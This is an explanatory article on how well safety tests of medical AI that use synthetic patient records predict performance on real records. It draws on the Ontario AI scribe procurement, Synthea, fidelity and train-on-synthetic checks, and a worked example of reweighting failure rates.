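# Do safety tests on synthetic records predict how AI models behave on real data?

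## What synthetic records are and what a test on them is meant to show

A synthetic record is a record of a person who does not exist. Rules, a trained generator or a language model can produce one. Hospitals, public agencies and researchers use these records to test AI systems that will later work with actual patients. A real record comes from the care of an actual person, and it is still real after the name and other identifying details are removed. Privacy law prevents testers from using many real records, so much of the safety testing of medical AI uses synthetic ones. It is still unclear how far the results apply to real patients.

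The Canadian province of Ontario ran such a test in 2024 while drawing up a list of approved AI scribes, which are programs that record a conversation between doctor and patient and draft the clinical note. Its procurement agency, Supply Ontario, gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated visits, and medical professionals graded the notes. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), 12 of the 20 systems that won approval wrote down a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine added things nobody said, such as a referral for therapy, and 17 missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes. These systems could still win approval because accuracy counted for only 4% of a bidder's score.

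To judge the risk to its own patients, a hospital that buys one of the 20 systems needs to know its failure rate, the share of cases in which it does the unsafe thing being tested for. The 60% figure is the share of systems that got the drug wrong, and two recordings per system are too few to show how often any one of them fails. A scribe that made an error in one of two acted visits might make one in every five real visits, or in every five hundred.

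*AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) reported that doctors disputed the result on other grounds. Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton, pointed out that the tests dated from 2024, when models were much less accurate, and that physicians are responsible for checking the draft. Both points suggest that the tests overstated the danger. The Auditor General noted that the bidders produced their notes offline, with no evaluator watching, and could have run the recordings several times or altered the output, which suggests that the tests understated the danger.

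All of these are arguments about external validity, which is how far a test result holds for the people, records and settings the testers want to describe. One common threat to it is distribution shift, a difference between the mix of cases in the test and the mix in later use. Tests on real records have this problem too, and a test on records from the wrong hospital can be a worse guide than one on well-chosen synthetic records. Tucker, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Generating high-fidelity synthetic patient data for assessing machine learning healthcare software* that a hospital's own data contain too much severe illness to represent the general population, because family doctors look after many of the milder cases. Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025) warn in *Synthetic data, synthetic trust* that findings from a specialist referral hospital may not apply to community clinics,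 which have different patients and resources.

### Five kinds of test material

Testers use five kinds of material, ranging from patients invented outright to real notes with a single false statement.

Rule-based simulation needs no patient records. Synthea, an open-source program, creates simulated residents to match each town's census figures and runs them through a set of disease modules, which are flowcharts with probabilities on their branches. *The validity of synthetic clinical data* (Chen, Chun and colleagues, 2019) describes an ear-infection module in which a child's chance of infection depends on age. An infection leads to a non-urgent visit, where the child has some chance of getting an antibiotic or a painkiller. Synthea had 38 modules at the time. They follow clinical guidelines, so the simulated doctors mostly do what the guidelines recommend. The output is coded data without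 narrative notes, so it suits tests of software that reads diagnosis codes but is little use for testing software that reads prose.

Trained generators start from real patients' records. Tucker and colleagues used records from British family practices to learn a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which, with the probabilities attached. To invent a patient, a program of this kind might draw an age, then a blood pressure from the range usual at that age, and so on through the diagram. The team also made "missing" a possible value, so that the invented patients have gaps in their records as real ones do. *Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS* describes a newer case study in which researchers trained generators on the records of about 181,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

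Fidelity is how closely the statistics of synthetic data match those of real data. *Synthetic data in medical research* (Kokosi and Harron, 2022) illustrates it with birth weight and length of pregnancy. High-fidelity data keep the link between the two, but low-fidelity data lose it and could pair a very premature birth with the weight of a full-term baby, even though each number looks plausible alone.

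A clinician or a language model can also invent a patient. A vignette is a short, invented case description written to test a clinician or a model. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, an account by the New York hospital system Mount Sinai of a study it ran, mentions 300 vignettes that physicians wrote and validated. In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) built whole charts from medical exam questions. One of their 1,268 patients is a 58-year-old man who had three emergencies in sixteen months: a perforated appendix with septic shock, a diabetic crisis and respiratory failure. Each emergency came from an exam question about a different man. A program joined the three cases because they shared diagnoses such as type 2 diabetes, and a language model then wrote the history that connects them.

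Real notes with surrogate identifiers are mostly genuine. De-identification means finding and removing or replacing the details in a record that could identify a person, which often leaves masks or blanks. Surrogate identifiers are the invented names, dates and numbers that fill those places. Park and colleagues prepared five real MIMIC-IV charts this way for a comparison in which physicians tried to tell real charts from invented ones and did no better than chance. They moved the dates into the years 2020 to 2024 while keeping the intervals between visits, gave masked clinicians fictional names, and standardized the layout, but they did not rewrite the clinical prose. A test of clinical reasoning on such notes therefore depends on genuine text, while a test of software that finds names depends on the invented identifiers.

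Finally, a tester can take a real note and plant one error in it. The Mount Sinai team added a single false recommendation to real discharge summaries. One was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus should drink cold milk, and several models accepted it. For *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024), medical students went through 488 real notes from three Seattle hospital systems and put an error into 244 of them, for example by replacing a diagnosis or a drug with a similar but wrong one. Every error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, so that a careful reader had a fair chance of catching it.

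### Why testers use invented material

Privacy law is the most common reason given for using synthetic records. Kokosi and Harron call data protection rules the main barrier to using health records in research, and describe access as slow and expensive even for those who get it. Tucker and colleagues say that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits the sharing of large samples of individual records with companies. Access to psychotherapy records is especially restricted. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) uses synthetic therapy conversations because ethics rules and HIPAA, the US health privacy law, block access to real transcripts, and few annotated ones exist anyway.

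Synthetic records offer less of a privacy advantage as they become more realistic. Synthetic notes that are as useful as real ones may carry over some of the real privacy risk, according to *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026). Koul and colleagues give the example of synthetic cancer data that reproduce a rare combination of traits, which can expose the patient it came from. Synthea avoids this problem because it uses no patient-level data, but the risk remains for a generator trained on a hospital's charts.

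Knowing the right answers may matter even more for a safety test. A real chart contains only what clinicians wrote down, which is less than what was true of the patient. If a model lists a diagnosis that the chart lacks, the model may be wrong or the chart may be incomplete, and the tester often cannot tell which. Park and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the diagnoses before the language model writes the narrative. For the man with three emergencies, the answer key lists exactly three acute diagnoses. The key still doesn't cover everything in his chart, which also mentions long-standing conditions. The scoring neither rewards nor penalizes a model for listing those.

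Invented material also gives control over rare cases. A tester who wants to know how a scribe handles a relative who keeps interrupting can hire actors instead of waiting for it to happen, as the US Veterans Health Administration did. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* (Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues, 2026) describes three days in February 2025 when 16 specialists saw patients played by actors while two competing scribes recorded every visit. The scripts included translators, family members and noisy interruptions. Trained generators offer much less of this control, because they tend to lose the rare cases in their source. Koul and colleagues also warn against producing 1,000 synthetic records from ten Native American patients, because this makes a tiny sample look large and a diverse population look uniform.

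Synthetic records are also easier to share. In the MEDEC collection, anyone can download the part built from exam questions, but the part that contains real Seattle notes requires a signed data use agreement. Unrestricted records make it far easier for two hospitals to run the same test, or for one hospital to repeat last year's test on this year's model.

### Four things a test might predict

One failure on an invented patient already proves something, namely that the system can fail in that way. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* builds a policy on this: systems should pass synthetic tests before any clinical testing, much as drugs go through laboratory and animal studies before human trials. But people usually want a forecast from a test as well, and four different forecasts go by the name of "safety". In rising order of difficulty they are:

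1. *Direction*: whether a safeguard helps or harms.
2. *Ranking*: which of several systems is safer.
3. *Rate*: how often a failure will occur.
4. *Unforeseen failures*: which failures nobody has thought of.

The direction of a change's effect is the easiest thing to show, because the tester compares a system with itself. Suppose a vendor adds a step that checks each drug name in the draft against the recording. The tester runs the same invented visits through the scribe with and without the step, so whatever is unrealistic about the visits affects both runs. The estimated benefit may be too large or too small and still have the right sign. The sign comes out wrong when the safeguard causes errors that the invented records don't trigger. If the checking step "corrects" unfamiliar drug names to familiar ones, it will look like an improvement when the invented patients all take common drugs,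 but it could do harm in a clinic where many patients take rare ones.

A tester who ranks two products can hold less constant, because the products may have different weaknesses and the test may happen to probe only one of them. In the veterans' study, one scribe averaged 38.3 points out of 50 for note quality and the other 33.1. Brunner and colleagues add that the lower-scoring product had technical reliability problems, and that when it overcame them the specialists often preferred how it organized the note. The order might well reverse at a site where the equipment worked smoothly. Kokosi and Harron mention a direct check on a predicted ranking, which is to compare two algorithms on both the synthetic and the original data and see whether their relative performance is similar.

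A failure rate is harder still to estimate, because the test needs both the right behavior on each type of case and the right mix of types. Suppose a scribe makes a serious error in 2% of quiet visits and 20% of noisy ones. A test in which half the visits are noisy will give a failure rate of 11%, while a clinic where one visit in ten is noisy will see 3.8%. Both figures are correct, and the gap comes entirely from the different mix of visits, which is a form of distribution shift. Something like this may have happened in the veterans' study, where the average score of 36.2 was worse than the scores reported from clinics that already use scribes. Brunner and colleagues meant the scenarios as a stress test, so their result is not a forecast for an ordinary week. They also note that other simulations and first-time trials produced similar ratings, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes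 from hard scripts and how much from doctors who had never used the software.

Synthetic tests are much better at finding one of the two kinds of unforeseen failure, in which a system does something strange with ordinary input. An acted visit can reveal this if a person reads the output with an open mind instead of just following a checklist. In the veterans' study, a blood and cancer specialist noticed that a note listed the patient's allergies as "none" when nobody had asked about allergies, and a neurologist noticed that both scribes turned a list of possible diagnoses into a single confident one.

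In other cases the surprise is in the input, because a real patient or chart contains something that no test designer imagined. The charts in *Synthetic Hospital* do not deliberately simulate missing data, contradictions or documentation errors, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that goes badly wrong on a self-contradictory chart could still score well there. Planted errors have a similar limit. MEDEC uses five error types, chosen from the most common questions in medical board exams. Each error must also contradict the rest of the note, which excludes any mistake that is consistent with it, such as a wrong dose that one doctor copied faithfully from another doctor's letter.

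## How closely generated health records resemble real ones

Researchers who build generators usually compare the synthetic records with real ones. The easiest way is to compare one variable at a time, such as age or heart rate. It is harder to check whether variables are related in the same way, whether small groups of patients are represented accurately, and whether risks estimated from synthetic data hold for real patients. Physicians can also read the charts and judge whether they look genuine. Synthetic records often do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another. The weaknesses matter most for a safety test, because AI systems often fail on unusual patients, whose records are also the hardest to reproduce.

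### Matching one variable at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is a common measure of how much a single variable's distribution differs between real and synthetic records. For heart rate, a researcher calculates the share of real patients and the share of synthetic patients at or below each value, such as 60 beats a minute. The KS statistic is the largest difference between the two shares at any value. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

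Good generators do very well on this measure. In *EHR-Safe*, Yoon, Mizrahi and colleagues (2023) trained one on hospital records from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of the MIMIC-IV database. The average heart rate was 82.6 in the real data and 82.2 in the synthetic data, with a KS statistic of 0.01. No variable they listed had a KS statistic above 0.06. The generator also reproduced the gaps in the records, with 36.5% of heart rate values missing in the real data and 35.7% in the synthetic data.

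The synthetic patients were less varied than the real ones, though. Average blood oxygen was almost the same (97.3 and 97.4), but its standard deviation fell by a third, from 3.4 to 2.3. The KS statistic for blood oxygen was still only 0.03, because it responds weakly to differences at the extremes. If a generator left out the 1% of patients with the lowest oxygen, who are in the most danger, and got everyone else right, the KS statistic would be 0.01, as good as the match on heart rate. Ordinary data cleaning can also discard the most extreme patients along with typing errors. Yoon and colleagues removed values beyond the 0.1 and 99.9 percentiles from the original data.

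### Links between variables, subgroups and calibration

A generator can match the distribution of each variable and still combine the variables wrongly, for example by giving kidney disease to the wrong patients. In *Synthetic but Not Realistic*, Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026) tested four kinds of generator for such errors. Their "real" data were also simulated, and described 50,000 imaginary Australian adults generated from public health statistics and a hand-drawn diagram of causes. The team therefore knew the true relationships between variables, but such data are probably tidier than actual records.

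All four generators reproduced the overall distribution of each variable. But when the team split the cohort into five groups by neighborhood disadvantage, the synthetic rates of conditions such as diabetes differed more from the real rates than they had in the whole cohort.

The team also estimated hazard ratios, the factors by which a trait such as smoking multiplies the risk of a heart attack or stroke. These ratios were roughly correct in the records from three generators, but several were much too large in those from the fourth, a diffusion model, which turns random noise into records step by step.

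A risk model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match actual ones, so that about one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the event. Kuo and colleagues fitted a risk model to each synthetic dataset, applied it to the original cohort and plotted observed event rates against predicted ones. Perfect calibration gives a line with a slope of 1, so they reported how far each slope was from 1. The best generator here was a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates records and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. For the whole cohort, the slope was 0.048 away from 1 for the model trained on its records, slightly better than the 0.065 for a model trained on the original data. A hospital that checked only this overall figure would have preferred the synthetic data, even though within the five neighborhood groups the distance ranged from 0.15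 to 0.35, against 0.04 to 0.08 for the model trained on the original data.

Finally, the team used a program that infers which variables directly affect which. Between 54% and 71% of the links it inferred from a typical synthetic dataset were absent from the reference diagram. A masked model, which hides parts of a record and fills them in again, came closest on this measure, but its calibration was off by up to 0.45 in the neighborhood groups. No generator preserved the subgroups, the effect estimates and the links between variables all at once.

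Another way to check everything together is to train a classifier to tell synthetic records from real ones. If the two are alike, it can only guess, and will be right about 50% of the time. In *On the evaluation of synthetic longitudinal electronic health records*, Achterberg, Haas and Spruit (2024) tried this with two open-source generators and 18,245 heart patients from MIMIC-IV. The synthetic records closely matched the real ones in the frequencies of sex, race and death in hospital, but the classifier was right 83% of the time for one generator and 89% for the other. Both generators showed signs of mode collapse, in which a generator produces believable records of too few kinds. Failing this check is stronger evidence than passing it, since a score near 50% may only mean that the classifier is weak.

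Subgroup errors also appear with very large amounts of real data. Ortuño, de la Oliva Roque and colleagues (2026) used the diagnoses of 908,673 people with diabetes in Andalusia in *High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million-Patient Diabetes Cohort*. Most of their standard fidelity scores were above 0.95 out of 1, but nearly 8% of the synthetic patients had no diabetes diagnosis, and the team had to discard them. Women were overrepresented, and relative errors in disease prevalence rose sharply for diseases that affect fewer than 5% of patients. The correlations between some pairs of rare diseases had the wrong sign.

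The team then checked for a pattern that doctors would expect. In the real data, women receive more diagnoses than men in early adulthood and old age, and men receive more between about 45 and 65. The researchers ran the same generator on the same data five times, changing only the random seed. One synthetic cohort followed the pattern closely, while another fluctuated in clinically implausible ways, even though it had the best score of the five for preserving links between pairs of variables. Someone who downloads a single synthetic cohort with excellent scores therefore can't tell from those scores whether it follows the pattern.

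### Charts that look right to physicians

Statistical measures don't show whether a single patient's story makes sense, so some teams ask physicians to judge. Physicians could not distinguish Park and colleagues' synthetic charts from real ones, and were right 53% of the time. But the comparison included only five real charts, so the result is weak evidence about the range of real charts. The physicians also judged individual charts, not the collection as a whole. Park and colleagues state that they wanted plausible individual cases and did not try to match the diseases of a real population.

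Physicians may also be judging records against a standard that real charts do not meet. *Patient-Zero* (2025) describes a generator that uses no real patient data. Senior physicians judged 60.7% of its synthetic records to be human-written, but only 75.0% of the real ones. They commented that real records often have missing fields and muddled logic, and the synthetic records scored higher for completeness. A generator can therefore do well with reviewers by producing records that are tidier than real ones. This is a drawback in a test, because a model may go wrong where an allergy field is blank or two notes disagree.

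Adding hand-made entries to synthetic records does not necessarily restore the irregularities of real ones. *Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints* (2026) describes a benchmark that started from Synthea patients. Staff acting as clinicians entered orders and nursing notes into a working record system. The data then passed through the same software as a client's data, so their format matched the product's. According to the paper, such scripted use can still reduce variety, simplify the pattern of missing data and leave demographic fields too clean.

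### Outcomes that Synthea hardly produced

Synthea does not copy patient records, so its fidelity depends on what its designers wrote into its disease modules. In a 2019 validation, Chen and colleagues compared the quality of care among about 1.2 million simulated Massachusetts residents with published figures. They chose four measures that matched Synthea's modules at the time.

| Measure | Synthea | Massachusetts | United States |
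|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 50 to 75 with up-to-date colorectal cancer screening | 68.7% | 77.3% | 69.8% |
| Deaths within 30 days of admission for worsening COPD, a chronic lung disease | 0.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| Complications after hip or knee replacement | 0% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Patients with high blood pressure who had it under control | 0% | 74.5% | 69.7% |

Two of the Synthea figures vary within the paper, but not enough to change the pattern. The abstract gives a different screening rate, 63%, and the death rate under a looser definition of a COPD admission rises to 4.7% in one place and 5.7% in another.

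Synthea was most realistic on figures its designers had built in. Its simulated residents had an average age of 40, against 39.1 in Massachusetts, because the program takes its population from the census. Screening was close to the national rate because a module can set the probability that a patient gets a test. What happened to patients after treatment was much less realistic. Synthea recorded no complications after 207 joint replacements. The real Massachusetts rate would give about six, and the probability of seeing none would be around 0.2%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Chen and colleagues offer a simpler one, which is that Synthea directly used a code for only one of the eight complications in the measure, pneumonia.

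Suppose a hospital uses these records to test a program that warns surgeons about complications. The records contain no complications, so the test can't measure what share of them the program misses. It can only count false alarms. A program that never gives a warning would get a perfect score, but in Massachusetts it would miss 29 complications in every 1,000 operations.

Records with a few bad outcomes are only slightly more useful for testing than records with none. The strict COPD measure found three deaths among 409 admissions, where the state's rate would give about 29. A program that misses one in five of the patients who die would still have a 51% chance of catching all three, but only about a 0.2% chance of catching all 29. Simulating ten times as many admissions would solve this problem, because they would include about 30 deaths. More records would not help with the joint replacements,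 because the modules never produce the outcome being measured.

None of the 241,311 simulated patients with high blood pressure ever had it under control. In a test on these records, an assistant that recommended another drug for every such patient would always look right. In a real clinic, about three-quarters of these patients would already be at their target, and an extra drug could give some of them dangerously low blood pressure.

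Synthea has since grown from 38 modules to more than 90. According to Synthea's *Releases*, its developers have updated the module for high blood pressure, rebuilt the one for metabolic syndrome and added one for sepsis. The earlier result of zero for blood pressure control is probably out of date. In *Info about medications*, a discussion on the project's code-hosting site, a user noticed that blood pressure returned to normal after the first prescription and was told that the program now takes a patient's current drugs into account when it sets blood pressure.

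According to the same reply, drugs in Synthea have no effect on patients unless someone has written a rule that gives them one. Alzheimer's drugs, for example, appear in the record but don't change the patient's decline. Software that looks for ineffective drugs would therefore find many of them when tested on these records, simply because no one had written rules for their effects. The release notes up to version 3.2.0 mention no change to complications after joint replacement.

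Newer versions of the tool can inherit such gaps. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *PySynthea*, rewrote Synthea in Python but kept the original disease modules unchanged. They observe that Synthea's users care more about freedom from privacy rules than about exact statistics. That priority is sensible for checking whether two record systems can exchange data. *Bridging the Generalisation Gap* (2025) similarly describes Synthea as aiming for plausible patient histories and lacking the fine control over case mix and hospital differences that researchers need to find where a model fails.

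### Training on synthetic records and testing on real ones

Many researchers prefer a more practical check called "train on synthetic, test on real" (TSTR). They train one model on synthetic records and an identical one on real records, then score both on records from real patients whose data was not used to train either. If the scores are close, the synthetic records contain most of what the model needed to learn. The check works for many tasks, including de-identification by software trained on synthetic notes.

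Risk prediction models are usually scored by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the event than to one who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Yoon and colleagues predicted death in hospital, and on MIMIC-III their best model had an AUC of 0.762 after training on real data and 0.736 after training on synthetic data. On eICU, a larger hospital dataset, the figures were 0.954 and 0.945.

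TSTR does identify bad generators. On MIMIC-III, one type of model had an AUC of 0.723 when trained on real data, 0.710 when trained on data from *EHR-Safe*, and 0.576 when trained on data from TimeGAN, an older generator. TSTR results can also conflict with the simpler measures. When Yoon and colleagues adjusted their synthetic data until no variable had a KS statistic above 0.01, the AUC fell from 0.749 to 0.730.

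The size of the loss also depends on the score used. Only about 10% of the MIMIC-III patients died, and for rare events many researchers also report average precision, which reflects how many of a model's alarms are correct. The best model's average precision fell by 14%, from 0.304 to 0.261, while its AUC fell by 3%.

The Andalusian team got a similar result when it predicted which people with diabetes would develop chronic kidney disease. The AUC was 0.73 with real training data and 0.70 with synthetic. Ortuño and colleagues consider this good enough, citing a suggestion that a loss of up to 5% is acceptable. The two models also gave similar weight to the same predictors. Yet these same synthetic cohorts had too many women and unreliable data on rare diseases. Of all the conditions compared, kidney disease, the outcome being predicted, differed most between the real and synthetic data.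 The AUC can stay high despite such errors because it depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. If a model doubles everyone's predicted risk, the AUC doesn't change.

Achterberg and colleagues found an even starker contrast. Their classifier easily recognized the synthetic heart patients, but models trained on those patients predicted death almost as well as models trained on real ones. The AUC was 0.57 with real data and 0.56 with synthetic data for the first generator, and 0.58 and 0.57 for the second. The difference was small partly because the task was nearly hopeless. The team had reduced the diagnoses to broad categories, so even models trained on real data predicted poorly. They still recommend TSTR as the closest check on usefulness for a particular task. They also argue that low variety may do no harm if the patterns needed for that task survive, which is a fair defense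 of using synthetic records for training.

The calibration check by Kuo and colleagues was also a form of TSTR, since the risk models were trained on synthetic records and tested on the original cohort. Calibration was excellent overall but poor in every neighborhood group. Kuo and colleagues cite a review in which more than 80% of studies relied mainly on statistical similarity and prediction scores, so published results may overstate how good generators are.

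### Repeating published studies

Epidemiologists have also checked synthetic data by repeating a finished study on it to see whether the conclusions hold. *Analyzing Medical Research Results Based on Synthetic Data* (Reiner Benaim, Almog and colleagues, 2020) did this for five studies at a hospital in Haifa, Israel. One measured how many patients on blood thinners also received a drug that protects the stomach. For most groups, the synthetic and real results were identical.

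Estimates were less stable for two small groups, of 882 and 417 patients. Across 1,000 synthetic datasets, they ranged from 10.5 percentage points too low to 8.5 too high. The average error was under two points, but a tester normally has only one dataset, and its error could be much larger. The system also censors values that could single out a patient, which protects privacy but removes some of the rare combinations that testers would want to include.

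Kapar, Günther and colleagues (2026), in *Can Synthetic Data Reproduce Real-World Findings in Epidemiology?*, repeated six studies on subjects from blood pressure to loneliness. They generated 2,000 synthetic datasets for each with a method based on decision trees. The main findings held up in all six studies. Small numbers were again less reliable. In a study of early heart attacks, six people in the comparison group had high blood pressure, but the typical synthetic dataset had 13.

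The team compared two ways of making synthetic data for two of the studies. General synthesis reproduced every variable in the original dataset. Task-specific synthesis first reduced the data to the variables that the analysis needed, with sums and categories already worked out, which cut the loneliness study from 47 variables to nine. The team then measured how far the confidence intervals from the synthetic data overlapped with the original ones, where 1 means that they coincide. Overlap was higher with task-specific synthesis, rising from 0.294 to 0.602 in the loneliness study and from 0.712 to 0.953 in a study of type 1 diabetes with 371 cases among about 101,600 people.

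Tailoring synthetic records to a question works because the generator has fewer relationships to learn, but the tester has to know the question in advance. If the known danger is bad dosing advice, for example, the tester can make sure the records relate kidney function, age and drug dose correctly. But they can't tailor the records to a failure that depends on a variable they had no reason to keep.

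### Why good training data can make a poor test set

TSTR trains a model on synthetic records and tests it on real ones. A safety test uses synthetic records to test a system that already exists, often one trained on large amounts of real text. Success in either use of synthetic records does not guarantee success in the other, because a model learns mostly from patterns that recur in many patients, while a safety test has to include the cases on which the system fails, and there may be very few of them.

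Synthetic records can easily pass a "train on synthetic, test on real" (TSTR) check and still hide every dangerous error an AI model makes. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, 100 have severe kidney disease. A dosing assistant recommends a dangerous dose for 60 of those 100 and gives safe advice to everyone else, so its true failure rate is 0.6%. If a generator reproduces the other 9,900 patients perfectly but leaves out the kidney patients, the assistant's failure rate on the synthetic records is zero. A model trained on those records to predict death would learn nothing about severe kidney disease, but patients with the disease make up only 1% of the real test data. Even if the model got every one of them wrong, its accuracy would fall by at most one percentage point.

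Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, used three small language models to rewrite millions of real notes. This should be an easy way to make synthetic notes, since the model is given the whole original. The team then trained and tested prediction models on the rewritten notes and, separately, on the originals. The models predicted death and readmission about as well with either set. With the rewritten notes, they were 4% to 10% worse at assigning detailed diagnosis codes, which depends on small facts in the note.

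Rewritten notes can lose many of the original facts without affecting the broad predictions. In a small sample checked fact by fact, one model's versions of notes longer than 2,000 words kept only 31% of the facts, and another's kept 72%. Rewriting in short pieces preserved more facts but introduced more false statements. If a note loses its mention of a penicillin allergy, the patient's predicted risk of dying in hospital may stay the same, but nobody can use the note to test whether an assistant overlooks the allergy.

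Conversely, records that make poor training data can still be useful in a test. A model trained on the charts of Park and colleagues would learn the wrong frequencies for most diseases, because the exam questions they are based on favor instructive cases over common ones. But the charts are hard enough to expose weaknesses. The best of ten models missed about half of the clinically relevant findings when it summarized a chart.

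## When a test score carries over from synthetic to real records

A failure rate is an average over a population of records, so it depends on which records the population contains. Imagine that a hospital sorts its notes into types. Let $r_k$ be the share of its real notes that belong to type $k$, and $f_k$ the share of those notes on which an AI system fails. The system's failure rate at the hospital is then

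$$R_{\text{real}} = \sum_k r_k f_k$$

A synthetic test set gives an average of the same form, with its own shares $s_k$ and its own failure rates $g_k$. The gap between the two averages has three parts:

$$R_{\text{real}} - R_{\text{syn}} = \underbrace{\sum_{\text{shared}} (r_k - s_k)\,g_k}_{\text{different mix}} + \underbrace{\sum_{\text{shared}} r_k\,(f_k - g_k)}_{\text{different behavior}} + \underbrace{\sum_{\text{missing}} r_k f_k}_{\text{missing types}}$$

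"Shared" types are those in the synthetic set, and "missing" types occur only in the real records. The mix differs if, for example, the synthetic set has too few messy notes. Behavior differs if the system fails more often on real messy notes than on synthetic ones, perhaps because the synthetic notes are less messy. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) makes a similar split for prediction models, but compares behavior only on kinds of cases that occur in both datasets, because there is nothing to compare when a kind of case is absent from one of them.

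In forecasts of how often chat models misbehave, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that errors from a changed mix of conversations and errors from an imperfect test environment can partly cancel. The overall rate in a test can therefore agree with the real rate even when both kinds of error are present.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI system makes a dangerous omission when summarizing 0.5% of plain clinical notes and 6% of messy ones, which are full of abbreviations, typing errors and pasted text. Suppose also that it behaves the same way on synthetic and real notes of the same type.

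| Type of note | Failure rate | Share of synthetic set | Share of real notes | Share of real notes, with faxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5% | 90% | 60% | 57% |
| Messy | 6% | 10% | 40% | 38% |
| Faxed scan | 30% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **1.05%** | **2.7%** | **4.1%** |

Leave the faxes aside for now. The real failure rate is more than two and a half times the synthetic one, and the whole gap comes from the mix. The tester can close it by reweighting, which means counting each synthetic note more or less heavily until the mix matches the hospital's. The weight for a note of type $k$ is $w_k = r_k / s_k$, and the corrected estimate is

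$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{k(i)}\, y_i$$

where $k(i)$ is the type of note $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the system failed on that note and 0 if it didn't. A plain note gets a weight of 60/90, or about 0.67, and a messy note gets 40/10, or 4. In a set of 10,000 synthetic notes, the system fails on 45 plain notes and 60 messy ones. After weighting, these count as 30 and 240 failures, which makes 270 in 10,000, or 2.7%.

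Reweighting takes little work because the hospital has to know what share of its notes are messy, but nobody has to work out the right answer for any real note. However, it increases random error. With only 1,000 synthetic notes, about six failures on messy notes would supply nearly 90% of the corrected estimate, and its margin of error would be about 1.9 percentage points, against 0.6 for the uncorrected one. Generating more messy synthetic notes would reduce this error, and is much easier than finding more real ones.

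Deciding what the types are is harder, because a database has a column for age but not for a trait like messiness. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) offers a way to estimate the parts of a performance gap, with confidence intervals. For text, it suggests sorting records by numerical summaries of their content or by concepts extracted by software, and adds that direct analysis of text needs more work.

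For a chatbot, even the mix of real inputs is partly a guess. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that what a user types next can depend on the model's last reply and on the interface's design. Past conversations therefore don't show for certain what future ones will contain, and any probability given for future performance depends on an assumption about that content.

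### Gaps that reweighting leaves open

Reweighting works in the example because the system treats synthetic and real messy notes alike. Real populations usually differ in more than their mix. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) reports that differences in measured characteristics cannot fully explain how results change between populations, although they can help predict the size of the unexplained part.

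A model's behavior can change greatly within one type of case, even when every record is real. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) took chest X-ray classifiers developed on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on images from other hospitals. One classifier detected 42.4% of cases of edema, or fluid in the lungs, at the NIH, but only 0.8% in CheXpert, a collection from another hospital. It still ranked CheXpert patients with edema above those without it fairly well, with an AUC above 0.82. But it reported edema only when a patient's score passed a cutoff chosen at the NIH, and almost every CheXpert patient with edema scored below that cutoff.

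A single correction factor would not have fixed this, because some detection rates rose. For example, a second classifier's detection rate for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, rose from 49.5% to 70.0%.

Record types that are missing from the test set are a worse problem. If 5% of the real notes in the invented example are faxed scans, and the system fails on 30% of them, the real failure rate is about 4.1%, and the faxes cause 37% of all failures. Reweighting still gives 2.7%, because no weight can increase the influence of notes that aren't in the test set. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) proves more generally that when real cases fall outside the range of the test cases, the difference in behavior is undefined, so nobody can estimate it from the test.

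A hospital that knows about its faxes can still set limits on the system's overall failure rate. Failures on plain and messy notes account for 2.6% of all notes. The system might fail on none of the faxes or all of them, so the overall rate must be between 2.6% and 7.6%. Grading a small sample of real faxes would narrow that range. The hospital can't set these limits for a type of record it hasn't noticed.

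Failures may also be concentrated in records unlike those used to develop the model. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) repeatedly developed a model on four hospitals' data and tested it on a fifth. It divided the fifth hospital's patients into ten equal groups by their similarity to the patients in the development data. At one hospital, prediction error rose gradually across the groups and then jumped in the least similar tenth, the kind of patients that synthetic data generators tend to leave out.

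### A guarantee that is too loose to use

Theory does provide a guarantee that needs no knowledge of how the system behaves. It uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares:

$$|R_{\text{real}} - R_{\text{syn}}| \le d_{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_k |r_k - s_k|$$

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) states the same bound in terms of accuracy. This simple version holds if behavior within each type is the same in both sets. Otherwise the distance has to include the differences within types, which makes it larger.

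The shares in the synthetic set and the real notes with faxes differ by 33, 28 and 5 points, so the distance between the two sets is 33 points. This guarantees only that the real failure rate is no higher than about 34%, although the actual gap between the synthetic and real failure rates is three points. The guarantee is too loose to help a hospital that would accept a failure rate of 2% but not 5%.

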